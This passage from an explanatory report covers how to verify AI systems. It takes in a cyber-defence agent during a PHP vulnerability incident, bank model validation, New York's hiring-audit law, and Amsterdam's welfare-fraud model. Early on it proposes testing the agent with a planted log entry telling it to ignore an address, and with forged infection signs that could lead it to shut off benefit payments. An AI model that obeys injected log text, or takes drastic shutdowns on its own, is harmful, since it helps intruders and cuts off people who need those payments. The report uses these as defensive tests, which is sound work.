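A defending agent may need to read every log, disconnect machines, reset passwords and install software, which are also the powers an intruder wants most. At the June hearing, Ogles called agents that act across networks "an entirely new attack surface". The PHP attacks show the danger with an ordinary security product. Attackers took control of 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out, because the firewalls' control pages ran on PHP. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* reports that in one network linked to the US government, the attackers then reached a server that managed the firewalls,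 extracted a password stored there and tried to get into every user's account.

The verifier should therefore run the same behaviour tests on this agent as on any other, plus some that suit its job. An attacker can write text into a web request knowing that it will be logged, so the verifier should plant a log entry telling the agent to ignore a particular address. The verifier should also forge signs of an infection on the server that pays benefits, and see whether the agent shuts the server off and stops payments that people need for rent.

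False alarms cause damage when an agent responds to them automatically. At the monitor's most sensitive setting, an agent that blocked the source of every alarm could interrupt thousands of legitimate connections a day. Fastly warned that several addresses on block lists for the PHP attack belonged to home and mobile connections carrying ordinary traffic. The city could let the agent isolate one laptop on its own but require a person's approval before it shuts down a service or changes an administrator's password.

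### PHP and the time left for checking

AI was only partly responsible for finding the PHP flaws. A PHP developer had noticed signs of the more dangerous one in 2024. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, the possible repairs risked breaking existing websites, and work stalled, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は"また起こる" 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). People working with AI then produced a working attack.

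| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11, 2026 | Calif, a security company, reports a working attack; OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
| October 17 | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers leak; PHP later moves its release forward by a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
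| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, which had early access to the repair, releases it too soon |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the repair to everyone |

PHP's developers had 71 days to write and check the fix, longer than the 52 days software makers took on average in 2021. But two groups had found the same cause on the same day, so attackers could have found it too. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the October 17 attacker learned of the flaws.

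By October the developers had handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and had published 15 numbered vulnerabilities since July. AI helped to check the reports, but people still had to judge them. The foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. A company that sends AI-generated reports without first reproducing the flaws takes time from the people who write the fixes.

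Website owners had far less time. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that once a repair is public, attackers can compare it with the old code and work out the flaw, often within hours. The PHP Foundation objected to Chainguard's early release for this reason, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). By the time most owners could download the repair, tools named after the flaws had been used from more than 100 internet addresses.

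Suppose that an untested patch has a 2% chance of breaking the city's claims system, at a cost of $100,000. A test that would catch any such fault is worth $2,000. If waiting carries a 0.001% chance per hour of a $2 million break-in, each hour of delay has an expected cost of $20, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than about four days. If attackers are already active and the chance is 0.1% per hour, each hour costs $2,000, and testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than an hour. These numbers are invented, but they show why the city should prepare its tests before it needs them. The set of old claims that it reruns every week would work well as one of these tests.

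Some organisations went offline to gain time. London's Metropolitan Police did so, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts now think the threat was exaggerated, since confirmed break-ins have been rare. The attack needs careful tuning for each target, which protected many sites, but Hacktron's test suggests this protection is already weakening.

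The developers could take longer to fix a related flaw that affected only users with an unusual combination of settings. In its *News Archive* (2026), PHP told users to switch off one feature and wait for the next regular release, which came about four weeks later. If users apply a temporary measure like this, people have time to check the permanent fix.

Many server owners never install the repair. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched on November 19. Owners who had patched found it hard to confirm that they were safe, because version numbers were unreliable and outside scans missed some vulnerable servers and flagged some safe ones. A verifier therefore has to log in to each machine and check what is running.

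A correct patch also can't recover what an intruder has already taken. One form of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without installing anything, leaving little evidence for investigators. If a server was exposed before the repair, the verifier should check that the city has changed those passwords and keys and ended every open login session, because a stolen session can keep working after a password change.

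## Checking AI used in finance, hiring and public services

In cyber defence, a verifier can often learn within minutes whether an attack worked. When a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an applicant, it may take years to find out whether the decision was right, and often nobody finds out. A bank, for example, never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. The quality of these decisions also depends on local circumstances, so someone has to check an AI model again in each setting where an organisation uses it.

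### Why a model needs a second check

The vendor's tests of the benefits agent may not reflect how the city uses it. The vendor may have tested it thoroughly on neatly scanned forms, but the city's claimants send phone photographs of crumpled pay slips. The vendor's testers had plenty of time to read each recommendation, whereas a caseworker with sixty claims to clear may approve them without checking. The city may also have added an instruction to query "unusual" income, which could flag a taxi driver every week because the job's earnings vary so much. An error rate that is acceptable for sorting the post may be intolerable when an error can stop somebody's rent.

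The share of a system's flags that are correct also depends on how common faulty cases are, as it did for the city's network monitor. Suppose a fraud screen flags 80% of faulty applications and 10% of sound ones. In a developer's test where half the applications are faulty, 89% of the flags are correct. In an office where only 7% are faulty, 38% of the flags are correct.

The deployer should be responsible for this second check, because it knows its own cases and staff, and it chose to rely on the model. The developer should answer for its claims about the model, supply the evidence for them, and warn customers before changing the model. A 2020 English case supports this division. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never checked whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex, either itself or through an independent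 verifier. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that the police could not pass their duty on to a supplier.

Deployers have promised less than developers. The White House Accord mentions companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them, but only six developers signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) leaves open whether deployers will follow.

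### Model validation in banks

Large banks have long had their models checked by people who didn't build them. One team might develop a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and a separate group looks for flaws in it, normally before the bank first uses it. American regulators call this "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Outside evaluators of frontier AI models rarely have the power to get a model changed.

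The validators examine the model's design and ask why the builders chose its inputs and assumptions. They also compare predictions with outcomes. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, about 200 should, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 230. If 260 borrowers default, the validators have to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has worsened, because people tend to default together in a recession. They keep monitoring the model after launch because customers and products change.

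Validators work for the bank, so their checks aren't fully independent. The checks work reasonably well for bad loans, because the bank loses money on them and wants to find the model's errors. The bank has less incentive to find good customers whom the model wrongly refuses, because it hardly notices losing them.

The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued this guidance in April 2026 to replace a version from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They also write that good validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is true, but a bank looking for savings could take it as permission to move its validators closer to the people who build its models.

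The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, promised a request for information about banks' use of such AI. That request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the risks of agents for themselves.

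Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators have started asking what limits banks place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether anyone can trace their decisions afterwards, and how to shut them down. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request for comment, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asks how examiners of banks' computer systems could tell unsafe uses of new technology from well-controlled experiments.

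The principles of bank validation suit general-purpose models well, but some of the methods don't. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, but an agent that negotiates a repayment plan with a customer produces no estimate to compare with an outcome. A validator can ask why a credit model uses a borrower's postcode, but can't ask the same about each of the billions of numbers in a language model, and the developer may not disclose what it trained the model on. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may not get a vendor's code or data, but still expects them to validate the product. For an agent, this mostly means testing its behaviour and firmly limiting what it can do without approval.

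Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions or data. This advice is even more useful for general-purpose AI, because a bank's loan, fraud and customer service agents may all run on one developer's model. The bank's model inventory should therefore record which underlying model each product uses.

### New York's compulsory hiring audits

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers that screen job candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

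The main number in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In this invented example, a tool screens 2,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 500 | 70 | 14% | 0.70 |

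American employment lawyers use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. The ratio for Black women is below 0.8 here. But comparing all women with all men gives 17% against 20%, a ratio of 0.85, and comparing Black applicants with white ones gives the same ratio. New York therefore requires auditors to report results for combinations of sex and race as well.

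The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If a fair tool selects 20% of everyone, a group of 50 applicants will get a ratio below 0.8 about one time in five, by chance. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids false alarms but leaves some small minorities unprotected.

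Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

The others did not necessarily break the law, because an employer without a covered tool needs no audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many did not.

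The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, which were probably among the more law-abiding because they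 had all published audits.

Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it had few resources and no evidence of widespread violations, but that lack of evidence isn't very reassuring because the department had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

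Most of this is explained by the law's design, which lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give that output more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

Publishing an audit is also riskier for an employer than not publishing one. The law sets no pass mark, but a rejected candidate could use a bad ratio in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Employers must commission the audit, but vendors usually hold the data that auditors need. Employers don't have to send their audits to a central register, and candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about.

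The city could make a small but very useful change by requiring every large employer to file a signed list of its hiring software, with a reason for each tool it considers exempt. If an employer had no audit, the list would help show whether it had no tools that needed one or had failed to comply. So far, the council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

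### How public bodies check their own tools

New York City's government has a similar problem with its own AI. State auditors found that it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

A public body should assess the impact of an AI tool before buying it. Officials write down what the tool is for, whom a mistake would hurt, how those people could appeal, and whether a simpler method would work. Then they test the tool on past cases. If the results are good, they run it alongside human staff on new cases. The staff don't see the tool's answers and the tool isn't given theirs, so that the comparison is between independent judgements.

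Once the tool is in use, appeals are an easy source of evidence, but they reveal only some of the mistakes. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 200 win, which exposes errors in 2% of refusals. The office then reviews a random 200 of the 9,500 refusals that were not appealed and finds ten wrong, which suggests about 475 more errors. The true error rate would then be nearly 7%, and most of the people affected never appealed, some perhaps because they did not understand the refusal letter.

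Outside reviewers may notice things that officials did not think to measure. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model for detecting benefit fraud after journalists and the data protection authority investigated it.

American federal agencies have had to follow minimum rules for "high-impact" AI since April 2026. DLA Piper (2025) explains that agencies classify a system by how they use its output, not its technology. A chatbot that finds the right web page might be exempt, but the same chatbot would be covered if it decided who gets a service. For high-impact uses, agencies must test before deployment, assess the impact, monitor for harm and train staff. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, they must stop using a system that doesn't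 comply unless a senior official grants a waiver, which the agency must publish.

After the April 3 deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it. Some had complied, a few appeared to have missed the date, and others had reclassified their systems. Reclassifying may be proper, but it gives agencies the same discretion that New York gave employers. An outside reviewer should read the list of systems agencies have decided are not high-impact.

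Britain relies more on publication and general law. Central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, and they write these records themselves. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, and public bodies have the equality duty that South Wales Police breached.

In 2024, campaigners used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis of a British model used to detect fraud in requests for benefit advances. The analysis had found disparities between groups, including by age and nationality. The Department for Work and Pensions saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because staff make the final decision. The strength of that safeguard depends on how often staff overrule the model when it is wrong, which a department can measure by planting wrong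 recommendations, as the benefits office did.

### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam checked its welfare model, Smart Check, much more carefully than most cities do. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and they find nothing wrong with more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more faulty applications.

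The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the tool's effects on privacy and human rights.

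The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates did not. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables at the council's request but went ahead.

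The city then had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of people with sound applications does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
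| What share of the people it flags had sound applications? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth. If the groups really differ in how often their applications are faulty, no adjustment can generally make all four measures equal across them. Amsterdam chose to focus on the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable, and a verifier should mainly insist that officials make this choice openly and before they see the results.

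In a trial without consequences for applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The data scientists then changed the weight given to each type of past case in training, and most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared.

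In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly better at picking out the faulty applications. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. In November the official in charge stopped the pilot, and later said that a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify.

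The model flagged too many applicants partly because more than half of its training examples deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference between the sexes would arise about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, or roughly a year's worth at the pilot's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The project's manager asked for another 12 months. Stopping was still defensible because the model had shown no benefit to justify the risk.

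The sources disagree about whether caseworkers also screened the model's applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening, so nobody could compare the two, while the Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse is right, the city lost its best comparison for judging the model just when the results began to affect people.

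Outside scrutiny was still useful because the journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had never checked. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. This arrangement is a good example for other audits, although the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

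Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. The register lists the tool as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff, a claim the pilot did not support.

### A checking plan for the benefits agent

The city with the benefits agent can improve on this by setting its sample sizes and stopping rules before it sees any results. It first draws up an impact assessment with tenants as well as officials, then works through these stages.

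| Stage | What happens | Claims checked | The city stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed claims** | The agent decides old eligible claims in each of four languages | 300 per language | It wrongly refuses more than six in total, or more than three in one language |
| **Silent running** | The agent and caseworkers decide the same new claims separately, and only the caseworkers' decisions count | 2,300 | The agent makes more mistakes than the caseworkers |
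| **Supervised use** | The agent recommends and an officer decides; a second officer decides a random sample without seeing the recommendation | 500 eligible claims a month for six months | The agent wrongly recommended refusing ten or more in a month |
| **Routine use** | The same, with less frequent checks | 500 eligible claims a quarter | The same limit |

A limit of six mistakes on the 1,200 closed claims is strict enough to show, at the usual 95% confidence, that an agent's error rate is below 1%, if the four languages count equally. An agent that wrongly refuses only 1 claim in 200 would pass more than half the time, but if no mistakes were allowed it would pass only about once in 400 attempts. The limit of three per language supports only a weaker claim, that the error rate in each language is below about 2.6%.

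The silent stage needs 2,300 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. Senior officers rule on every claim where the agent and the caseworker disagree, and review a sample of the claims where they agree.

The monthly limit of ten balances the risk of missing a problem against the risk of stopping the agent needlessly. If the agent's true error rate were 3%, the rule would stop it in the first month 93% of the time. If the rate were exactly 1%, the rule would stop it needlessly in about 3% of months, or in about one six-month trial in six. The city can accept that because a needless stop means paying for some overtime, whereas people lose their homes when a problem is missed. Checking 500 claims a month at 20 minutes each is a full-time job for one officer.

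Some events should stop the agent at once, regardless of its average performance. They include a refusal letter sent without an officer's approval, a file opened without permission, and a gap in the logs. The city also has to decide in advance who can order a restart, and that person shouldn't be the official who bought the agent.

Every update raises the question of how much of this to repeat. The answer depends on what has changed.

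| Change | What the city does before relying on the agent again |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the underlying model | Reruns all 1,200 closed claims and the permission tests, then runs the new version silently for two weeks |
| The vendor edits the agent's standing instructions | Reruns the claims that the edit could affect, plus 100 others at random |
| The eligibility rules change | Has officers work out new answers first, because the old ones may now be wrong |
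| Nobody announces a change, but the weekly rerun gives different answers | Returns decisions to caseworkers until the vendor explains |

The quickest way to check a model update is to run the old and new versions on the same claims and read only the ones where they differ. If they disagree on 2% of 1,200 claims, an officer has 24 to read. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the city still needs to score the new version against the right answers. The city should also replace some of the test claims each time and never show any of them to the vendor.

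The contract should keep the old version available for a few weeks after an update, so the city can go back to it. The city also has to keep enough trained caseworkers to take over from the agent. If it has laid them off to pay for the agent, it will be very reluctant to stop using it, even if the second officer finds many wrongful refusals.
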